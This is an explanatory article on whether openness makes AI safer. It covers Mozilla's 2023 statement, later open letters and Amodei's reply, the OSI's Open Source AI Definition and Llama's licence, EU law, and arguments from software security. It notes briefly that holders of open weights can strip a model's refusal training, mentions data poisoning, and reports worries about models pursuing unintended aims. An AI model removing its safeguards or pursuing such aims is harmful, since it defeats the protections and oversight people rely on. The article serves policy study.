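# Openness and safety in AI: Mozilla's 2023 statement, the Open Source AI Definition and the arguments from software security

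## Mozilla's 2023 statement and the case against it

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means publishing the parts of an AI system so that people outside the company that built it can run, study and change it. Developers, researchers and governments disagree about whether this makes AI safer. In October 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, published a statement arguing that it does, and 1,821 people signed it. Many opponents accept that openness has served ordinary software well. They doubt that it will do the same for very capable AI models, which might help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and which nobody can take back after publication.

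### Weights, hosted models and open models

Most of the dispute concerns a model's weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model produces good outputs. A modern AI model consists of its weights and the code to run them, so anyone who has both has the model. Training the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

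The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models. At the most closed level, a company lets no outsider use the model, as Google did with Flamingo. The next levels cover hosted models, which run on the provider's own servers. Users reach them through an app (Midjourney v7) or from their own programs through a programming interface (Anthropic's Claude 4). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. The provider of a hosted model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user, or change the model for everyone at once.

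Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run them on their own machines, so the provider loses those powers. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data and code and puts no restrictions on use. BLOOM, from the BigScience project, is not quite fully open, because its weights, data and code are public but its licence limits what people may do with them.

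*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that companies often call a release "open" when they have shared only the weights. People who download such a model can run and alter it, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch because they lack the data and code that produced it.

### The statement and its week

On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and on 1 and 2 November the British government hosted world leaders at its AI Safety Summit. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of fear-mongering and "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He feared that their lobbying would lead to rules that left a few companies in control of AI.

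Mozilla's leaders shared part of that fear. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a commentary from the following week, they welcomed much of the executive order but disliked the summit's reliance on self-regulation by AI companies. They also disliked hints at the summit that governments might license large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which is a few hundred words long, concedes that malicious people can abuse open models and ill-equipped developers can deploy them, but adds that the same is true of proprietary technology. The signatories' main premise is that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, which they say they have seen "time and time again". They conclude that it is naive at best, and dangerous at worst, to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against society-wide harm. They also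 argue that history shows governments that rush into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation.

Some of this argument is weaker than it looks. The signatories point out that closed models are risky too, but they don't compare the two kinds, so they haven't shown that open models are no riskier. Denying that proprietary control is the *only* path is also a modest claim, since someone who wanted to keep a few dangerous models closed and open all the rest could agree with it. The last line, that openness is "an antidote, not a poison", is a much stronger claim than the preceding argument supports.

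The premise about scrutiny could close that gap, but the signatories give no example of it. Mozilla gave one a week later in *A Third Way on AI*, saying that open source had already caught critical bugs in AI development tools. It linked to ShellTorch, a set of flaws that exposed AI servers to attack. Those flaws were in the software around a model. People can read that software line by line, but finding a fault in the model's weights is a different task.

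The signatories wanted investment in openness for three purposes:

- to speed up the understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research and shared knowledge;
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
- to lower the barriers for new companies and groups that want to build AI responsibly.

Open weights help with the first and the third. The second does not strictly need them, since a law could give regulators access to a hosted model.

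The signatories describe a continuing debate about what "open" means for AI. They do not try to settle it and refer instead to a spectrum "from open source to open science". They also say they hold different views on how developers should manage and release open source AI.

This looseness probably helped the statement attract such a broad range of signatories. They include the security technologist Bruce Schneier, Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, her French counterpart Jean-Noël Barrot, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Some signatories had a commercial stake, among them three people from Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models. Others, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, are critics of the industry. Meta's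 LeCun signed, as did Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the body that maintains the accepted definition of open source software. A year later the OSI defined open source AI in terms that exclude Meta's Llama models, and the two organisations became opponents.

### From the 2024 letter to the letter of July 2026

Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to collect views on powerful models with widely available weights. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, replied in March 2024 with a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Mozilla (2024) counted nearly 50 signatories, including the OSI and Schneier.

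The letter *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) took up the comparison missing from the 2023 statement. It argued that policy should rest on evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. If someone claims that open models make disinformation easier, they should be asked how much easier than with Photoshop or with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's hosted image generator. The letter also dropped any suggestion that openness is always the cure, saying that in some situations it "may exacerbate risks from AI". For those cases it favored enforcing specific laws, such as those on civil rights and unfair trade. It warned that broad export controls on weights could do the kind of harm that controls on encryption in early web browsers had done to international online commerce.

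Marginal risk is a fair standard for judging a single release but works less well for a long series of them. If officials compare each new model only with the models already out, every release may look acceptable while the total risk climbs, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises. The consultation ended well for Mozilla's side. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency in charge, found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it advised the government to build the capacity to monitor models and to act as they improved, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. In August 2024 Mozilla opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, on similar grounds. Its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would harm the open-source community and make AI "less safe — not more".

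Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, revived the argument in 2026 by coming close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of improper distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.

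On 24 July 2026 a group of companies and organisations replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported that day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that the letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and Mozilla but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Anthropic had still not signed when Microsoft closed the list, which had more than 270 names.

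Much of the 2023 reasoning returns in the letter: closed models fail too, many examiners find more flaws than a few, and open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. The signatories added several arguments:

- **National advantage.** American leadership depends on AI spreading through factories, hospitals and farms, and open weights make it cheap enough to spread.
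- **Defence.** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
- **Single points of failure.** A country that relies on a few closed models suffers badly when one of them fails or someone breaks into it.
- **Distillation.** It is a normal technique, and the law should deal with abuses of it narrowly.

They also conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that people cannot easily trace or reverse modified versions. They made a more cautious claim about safety than Mozilla had in 2023, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to it.

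The 2026 letter is also narrower than the 2023 statement, which covered openness in general, including open science. The letter is about weights, and a company can sign it without publishing any training code. The argument from defence is also less specific to open models than it appears, because a defender can rent a capable hosted model. Open weights additionally let the defender alter the model and run it in private without the provider's permission, but they let an attacker do the same.

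Mozilla signed the letter despite its differences with many of the companies on the list. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, explained that it signed because it agreed with the letter's "spirit and substance", above all on safety. But he also argued that the debate should no longer centre on the model. Two developers can use the same open model, one to build a telephone scam and the other a nurses' advice line. The two systems differ in the software around the model, which determines what each can access, remember and do. If he is right, publishing the weights affects safety less than either camp tends to assume.

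### The opposing case

Opposition to open release is older than Mozilla's statement. Krikorian recalls that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in the summer of 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Academic researchers Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed case that autumn. They grant that open-sourcing has brought substantial net benefits for most software and most AI, but argue that some highly capable models of the near future may pose risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits. They conclude that developers should not open-source such models, "at least not initially".

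The most direct challenge to Mozilla's premise is that scrutiny's record of improving software may not extend to models with dangerous abilities. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, calls such systems "unsecured", wants no legal exemptions for them, and would hold their developers and deployers liable for harm from foreseeable misuse.

Amodei set out his current position in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thinks this danger is the same whether or not they publish the weights. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue aims their makers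 did not intend. He thinks open-weights models may well pose a greater risk here than closed ones, because developers can hardly impose safeguards on them, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he sees no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, since the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Instead of a ban, he asked for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He added that the testing would work only if it were global and included China.

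Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He disputed their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as the American COVID-19 vaccine programme had shown. He wanted to settle such questions by testing each model.

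That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what should happen if an open-weight model turns out to have dangerous abilities and nobody knows how to make its safeguards durable. If failing the test blocks the release, the model is in effect banned. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander called Anthropic's statement ambiguous largely for this reason, noting that the industry expects open-weight models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei's partial answer was that new training methods might make open weights safer. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that open models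 run on.

For now, policy in Washington favors the position of the letter's signatories. On 4 August 2026 the White House showed AI companies its plan for voluntary government testing of models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan included an exemption for open models. The exemption covers American open-weight models, though the government may review them later if their abilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). As of mid-October, Washington had not blacklisted Chinese open-weight developers either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

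### Where the sides part

Who is right depends on three questions that charges of self-interest cannot settle: what a developer must publish before a system counts as open, whether public scrutiny finds the flaws in a model, and whether anyone can repair a known flaw in copies that other people have already downloaded.

How open-source AI is defined matters for safety because outsiders can examine only what they have. The Open Source Initiative says in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that without data and code, users may be unable to fully audit or secure a system. If so, outsiders can examine less of most models the July letter defends than the comparison with open-source software suggests.

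The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports Mozilla's argument about scrutiny, stating that a wider pool of researchers makes it more likely, but not certain, that someone will identify a harmful flaw. Hosted models have their clearest advantage in repair, because a provider can correct a hosted model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and hope that people switch. Krikorian replies that providers could only ever cut off their own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers.

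## What counts as open source AI, and why Llama does not qualify

"Open source" has had a settled meaning in software since the late 1990s, when Bruce Perens wrote the Open Source Definition. The OSI, which he co-founded, uses it to approve licences. An open source program must come with its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, and its licence must let anyone change the program and pass it on. The licence may not discriminate against persons or groups (point 5) or against fields of endeavour (point 6). Under point 6, for example, it cannot forbid using the program in a business or for genetic research.

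### Llama and the software definition

Under Meta's Llama Community License, most people can download the weights, adapt them and build them into a product free of charge. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before a model's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Everyone else must follow an acceptable use policy that forbids, among many other uses, running critical infrastructure with the model. The Llama 4 licence, as a contributor quoted it on the Open Source Initiative's forum, withholds the rights to multimodal models (those that take in images as well as text) from people domiciled or companies based in the European Union. Scout and Maverick, the two main Llama 4 models, are multimodal.

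The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* objected to Llama 2 because its licence restricts commercial use for some users and its acceptable use policy restricts what anyone can use the model for. A year later, the organisation's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* stressed that the Llama 3 licences failed the existing Open Source Definition, so no new definition for AI was needed to reject them. It accused Meta of open washing, critics' term for calling a product open source when its terms or missing parts deny users the usual freedoms. It also complained that the newer licences excluded everyone in the EU, which overstates a clause about multimodal models.

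When the OSI published its definition for AI in October 2024, Meta replied that there is no single definition of open source AI and that the older definitions did not cover the complexities of today's models. Part of the reply appears in slides for the OSI's *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025). The second point is fair about training data, since developers still disagree about what a model's "source code" is. But it doesn't make Llama's licence open source, because the user threshold and the acceptable use policy would disqualify an ordinary program too.

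Meta has since released a model under a standard licence, Apache 2.0, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). The model, Muse Glimmer, came out in August 2026 and has 30 billion parameters, making it small enough for a personal computer. Apache 2.0 is OSI-approved and sets no limits on who may use a product or why. At the same time, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open source the better way to develop AI fairly, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026).

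Two months later Meta released the far larger Muse Spark Open on stricter terms. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) reports that the licence bars military and critical-infrastructure uses and requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to the model. Riley puts the threshold at $20 million of revenue over twelve months, whereas Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) puts it at $20 million a month. Meta thus reserved its conditions for the model that other companies could most profitably resell. Meta does at least call the model "open-weight" rather than open source in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

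### A definition for AI

A standard licence is not enough to make Muse Glimmer Open Source AI, because the definition that the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024 covers more than licences. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it for any purpose, and to share it with or without changes. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have the system in the form that a developer would prefer for modifying it. For a machine-learning system, that form has three elements:

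- **Data information:** a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it.
- **Code:** the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system.
- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings that result from training.

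All three must come under terms that the OSI approves. Those terms may require anyone who modifies the system to release their version under the same terms, as some software licences do. A developer who wants to call weights "Open Source weights" must also meet the other requirements.

The Open Source Initiative began working on a definition of open source AI in 2022. Its partners feared that a slow process would leave European regulators to write their own, so its board set a deadline of October 2024. The board also insisted on real examples of systems that met the definition.

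In February 2024 four groups of volunteers, each assigned to one system (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV), voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share it. The Llama 2 group included two Meta employees, and the Pythia group included three people from EleutherAI, the research institute behind Pythia. The combined votes put the parameters, the model's architecture and the code for training and running it in the "required" category. Code for preparing data was rated "likely required". Training datasets were rated only "maybe required", as were research papers and usage documentation.

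The OSI says it drew the line between "likely" and "maybe" arbitrarily, to test whether its definition could exclude Llama without requiring the training dataset. It also wanted to keep Pythia, whose dataset faces a legal challenge in the United States. So the OSI chose its criteria partly by looking at which models they would let in. This is defensible, since a good definition should fit the clear cases, but it makes the votes poor evidence that people can do without the data. The count was also flawed because only the Llama 2 group could cast negative votes. The OSI removed those votes after someone noticed the problem in September 2024, and says the results stayed the same.

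Volunteers then tried out drafts of the definition on 13 systems whose makers described them as open. Most could not finish their reviews, because they could not find the necessary documentation in public. The results that the OSI did publish fall into three groups:

| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (AI2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
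| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* states that these results are not certifications and that the organisation will continue to review legal documents, not individual AI systems. Developers therefore judge their own systems first, and outsiders who want to check their claims must search for the same kinds of documents that most of the volunteers failed to find.

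### Llama, OLMo and Mixtral under the same test

Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0 but did not publish the training data. Comparing Mixtral with Llama 2 and OLMo helps distinguish a model's license terms from how much of the model its developer releases, which people often confuse.

| Requirement | Llama 2 | OLMo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may use it for any purpose | No | Yes | Yes |
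| Anyone can download the parameters | Yes, after accepting Meta's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Complete training code | No | Yes | No |
| Data information | No | Yes, and the data too | No |
| Open Source AI | No | Yes | No |

Mixtral's users can do what they like with the model, unlike Llama's users, but they know little more than Llama's users about how it came to behave as it does. Many popular models are in the same position. The Open Source Initiative noted in 2026 that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report had OSI-approved licences, but said this did not make them Open Source AI. Muse Glimmer will be in the same position unless Meta publishes its training code and data information.

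### The dispute over data

OLMo's developers published more than the definition requires. A developer must describe all the training data, list which data is publicly available and where to get it, and list which data others can obtain from third parties, including for a fee. The definition does not expressly require developers to release the data itself.

The OSI's explanations are stricter than its definition. According to its FAQ, a developer must share any data that people can lawfully copy and pass on. A detailed description is enough only for data that nobody can share, such as patient records, and a hospital should be able to use that description to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. So a developer that only described a dataset it could lawfully publish would seem to satisfy the definition but not the FAQ. The OSI could remove the discrepancy by adding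 a sentence to the definition.

Critics think even the stricter reading is too lenient. Many regard training data as a model's source code and the weights as the equivalent of a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. By that analogy, a model without its data is no more open source than a program without its code. The Open Source Initiative's *Takeaways from the “Defining Open AI” community workshop* records an early version of this argument. Some AI developers at the workshop said they did not need the original dataset to modify a model, though they would need a precise description of it. A few other participants answered that the data was more or less the source code.

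The analogy between model weights and a compiled program is only partly right. A programmer can do little with a compiled program, but a developer can fine-tune weights on new examples and get a usefully different model without seeing the original data. However, someone who wants to know whether the model learned an unwanted behavior from a particular source, or who wants to retrain it without that source, may need the data. Since the freedom to study is one of the four freedoms, the critics have a stronger case on study than on modification.

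The OSI's answer is mainly legal. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that EU copyright rules let developers train on copyrighted material but not redistribute it. Patients may agree to have their records used to train a medical model but not to have them published. Countries also disagree about what is free to share. Italy, for instance, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*. An article on All Things Open adds that requiring developers to publish their training data would limit Open Source AI to smaller datasets while its closed competitors used everything.

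These are good reasons for a developer to withhold data, but weaker reasons for giving the resulting system the same name as one whose data anyone can inspect. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) considers the OSI's choice probably the more pragmatic one, but would have preferred to reserve "open source" for systems with open data. It also points to the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which avoids the dilemma by sorting models into three tiers. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, rejected the idea of a spectrum and insisted on a threshold.

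Whether safety work needs the training data itself or only a description of it depends on the problem. Data information can help a company that builds on a model to assess bias or legal risk. The OSI also lists checks against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. A description of a dataset might show that it drew on a website open to tampering, but it would not show the planted examples. Some research on models has also needed OLMo's actual data.

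Perens and Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, were among the definition's first critics. A year after its release, they told FOSS Force, a news site about open source, that they had not changed their minds. The site listed the lack of a requirement for open training data first among the community's objections, but Brock and Perens had others. Brock thought a second definition was unnecessary and said it had encouraged others to invent their own, including in a report sponsored by Meta. She preferred to define openness separately for software, data and weights. Perens said that most AI companies did not accept the OSI's authority and that open washing, which the definition was supposed to reduce, was still the problem.

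He is right that it persists. The OSI acknowledged in its 2025 review that many people still say "Open Source AI" when they mean open weights. It also reported some progress. The developers of Granite and DeepSeek R1 were publishing more of their training code, and EleutherAI had released an open dataset called the Common Pile. Open Future took Meta's public rejection of the definition as a sign that the definition was putting pressure on companies. Meta's use of the term "open-weight" for Muse Spark Open is consistent with that interpretation, though Meta may have had other reasons.

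Revision has been slow. All Things Open promised that its conference session *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) would include news of recommendations to the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) for an updated version. A year later version 1.0 was still in place. The OSI invited academics, companies, governments and civil society groups to Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026 to examine the definition's effects (*Open Source AI Salon*, 2026). In November it described that meeting as the first in a series on the definition's future (*Open Source AI Salons*, 2026).

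### Licences that forbid harmful uses

BLOOM's developers published a large part of its training data along with the weights and code, so outsiders can examine it far more thoroughly than Llama or Mixtral. It still does not qualify as open source AI, because its licence forbids certain uses and the definition requires that a system be usable "for any purpose". Such use restrictions are typical of "responsible AI licences", which try to combine open access with limits on harm.

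Developers who choose these licences want to publish a model without permitting every use of it. A use restriction gives them a legal claim against a company that breaks it, even where no law yet forbids the conduct. The licences usually require anyone who distributes a modified model to pass on the restrictions. Open Future notes that a substantial share of openly available models carry such terms, and criticises the OSI for ignoring this. It also reports an ongoing debate about whether a restricted release can still be meaningfully open.

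The OSI rejects restrictions on use mainly because nobody can tell in advance which uses will turn out well. Its example is the Linux kernel, the core of a free operating system, which now runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. It notes that Llama's policy forbids work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which could benefit society greatly. Even a requirement to obey the law causes problems when laws conflict or are unjust. The ban on giving medical advice in BLOOM's licence would also rule out many helpful applications along with the dangerous ones.

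The Open Source Initiative (OSI) treats safety as a separate matter for developers and governments. Its definition neither requires responsible practices nor prevents developers from following them. The OSI's *Towards a definition of "Open Artificial Intelligence"* reports that one participant in an early meeting said openness "does not automatically mean ethical, right or just".

If developers give up use restrictions, the world probably loses little protection against the people whom opponents of open release fear most. A contract will not deter someone planning a biological attack. Even respectable users may pay little attention to the restrictions. Lambert expects many to ignore the Muse Spark Open licence, which no court has tested, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Meta also gave the model extra safety training before publishing the weights, rather than relying on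 the licence alone.

Restrictions are more useful against an identifiable company with money to lose. A developer could use one to stop a surveillance contractor or an arms manufacturer from using its model. A developer who releases the model as Open Source AI gives up that power and must either accept such uses or persuade a legislature to forbid them. The alternative is to keep the model closed.

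### Why the label matters in European law

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The Act exempts them from this duty if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The OSI argues in its 2025 review that loose use of the term "open source" undermines the rationale for such exemptions, which assume that anyone can build on an open model. A company that wrongly claims the exemption also leaves regulators with less information about its model.

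Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama's 700-million-user threshold therefore disqualifies it under these guidelines too.

The Commission is more lenient than the OSI about licence terms that restrict harmful uses. It accepts narrow restrictions on applications that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. A carefully written responsible AI licence could therefore qualify for the European exemption and still fail the OSI's test. The Act also does not require developers to publish their training data or the data information that the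 OSI requires, so a model such as Mixtral can earn the exemption even if it fails the OSI's test because its developer withholds this information.

The exemption does not cover models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Meta used nearly four times that many to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, so even a fully open-source licence would probably not have exempted it from the documentation requirements.

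## Does public scrutiny find the flaws? Many eyes and Kerckhoffs's principle

Supporters of open models borrow two ideas from security. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The many-eyes claim is that people find flaws in published code quickly because many can look for them. Both ideas underlie the July 2026 letter's argument that transparency can be more secure than obscurity.

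### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, wanted better ciphers for the French army. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. His reason was that an army giving every commander a secret codebook could lose a copy in any battle. A key is short enough to memorise, and its users can change it whenever they like.

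Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy, but he didn't think publishing a cipher made it strong. Strength was a separate requirement, the first on his list. He complained that French professors were teaching public ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could crack in under an hour. He blamed their weakness partly on the lack of any serious work on codebreaking.

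The usual safeguard in AI is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove that safeguard, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* points out. A supporter of openness might conclude that a safeguard that works only while the weights are secret was never much protection, while an opponent might conclude that the developer should not release the model. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't establish either conclusion.

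A supporter of openness who cites Kerckhoffs overlooks that he allowed the defender one secret, the key. A cipher protects a message from someone who has the machine but lacks the key. Someone who downloads a model has the whole machine, including the ability that the safeguard was supposed to block, and the developer holds no key. With a hosted model, the secret weights serve as the key. But an army can change a stolen key before it sends the next message, while a company cannot make stolen weights useless. A single theft would therefore end the protection that secret weights provide, though until then they keep out everyone who can't steal them.

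The principle counts more clearly against hiding how safeguards work. A provider could publish the design of its filters and monitoring, invite outsiders to attack them, and still keep the weights private.

Kerckhoffs's principle is not enough to establish the opponent's conclusion, which also requires that the model have a dangerous ability people cannot easily get elsewhere and that the likely harm outweigh the benefits of release. If a small model can't help anyone build a weapon, removing its safeguards changes little.

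### Many eyes in open-source software

Eric Raymond, a programmer who co-founded the OSI, made the many-eyes claim in his late-1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. In a longer version, he claimed that if a project has enough testers and co-developers, they will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Meneely quotes this version in full in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011).

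Publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. In 2012 its developers released a version that lacked a length check. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. Nobody reported this flaw, known as Heartbleed, until 2014. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, later said of such cases that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. After Heartbleed, the foundation set up a programme to support neglected projects like OpenSSL.

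In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately added a backdoor to xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, after contributing to the project for more than two years and becoming one of its maintainers. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Part of its code was in test files that people cannot read as text, and the script that activated it was in the release packages but not in the public code repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. He caught it within weeks, before most users had installed the affected versions.

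Both sides can use this case. Freund could trace the delay to its cause because the software was open source. But the project's openness to contributors had also let the attacker in, and Freund first noticed the software's odd behaviour, rather than finding the flaw by reading the code.

Single cases can't show how well many eyes work in general. In *Secure open source collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) counted how many developers had changed each file in the Linux kernel and checked which files later turned out to have security flaws. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a known flaw as the rest. With later data, Meneely found flaws in 44.4% of the files changed by nine or more developers and in 2.9% of the others. Still, the files changed by nine or more developers made up fewer than a tenth of all the flawed files. The pattern also appeared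 in the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, where files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to have a flaw.

These figures are weaker evidence against Raymond than they look. The researchers counted people who changed the code, and each change can introduce a mistake. Large, central files probably get more changes and more mistakes regardless of how many people read them. People may also search those files more thoroughly, and the study could count only flaws that someone had found. The study also found that files were more likely to have flaws when separate groups of developers had worked on them without otherwise collaborating, which supports Raymond.

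Meneely and colleagues (2014) later came closer to counting readers by analysing 159,254 code reviews and 667 flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to have flaws, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to have flaws if their reviewers had previously helped to review security fixes, which suggests that reviewers' experience matters more than their number.

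### Does openness help attackers or defenders more?

People who look for flaws may want to exploit them instead of fixing them. In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson set out the conditions under which openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He used a standard model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it.

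Suppose that each bug has a failure rate ε, the chance that an hour of random testing triggers it. The chance that the bug survives t hours of testing is e^(−εt). The failure rate of the whole system, E, is the sum of the rates of all surviving bugs. In large, well-tested systems, rare bugs greatly outnumber common ones. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of the argument, puts the number of bugs with rate ε at roughly K/ε, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Adding up the surviving bugs then gives:

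E ≈ ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε ≈ K/t

So doubling the testing halves the failure rate. Suppose that closing the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. The defenders' t hours of testing then find only as many bugs as t/λ hours would with the code, which leaves more bugs in the system. But attackers also take λ times as long to find each remaining bug. The two effects cancel, and the failure rate is still K/t.

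For example, let K be 50, let λ be 5 and let the defenders test for 10,000 hours. With open code, the failure rate is 50/10,000, or 0.005 an hour, so an attacker needs 200 hours on average to find a flaw. With closed code, the defenders' work is worth only 2,000 hours. An attacker with the source code would need just 40 hours to find one of the remaining flaws, but an attacker without it takes five times as long, which is 200 hours again. The balance changes when only one side has the code:

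| Who can read the code | Value of the defenders' testing | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10,000 hours | 200 hours |
| Neither side | 2,000 hours | 200 hours |
| Defenders only | 10,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Attackers only | 2,000 hours | 40 hours |

The third row describes a company that keeps its code secret but lets its own staff read it. By the same formula, the company would gain from opening the code only if outsiders increased total defensive testing by a factor of more than λ, which is 5 here. Anderson expected the advantage of insider testing to be small for a large commercial product, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source code would soon do far more testing than the staff had done.

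The result assumes that there are many independent bugs and that people find them at random and fix each one immediately. Anderson stressed that real systems break these assumptions. Some departures favor openness. Programmers may write more carefully when others will read their code, which lowers K. Companies with closed products often keep quiet about bugs until publicity forces them to act.

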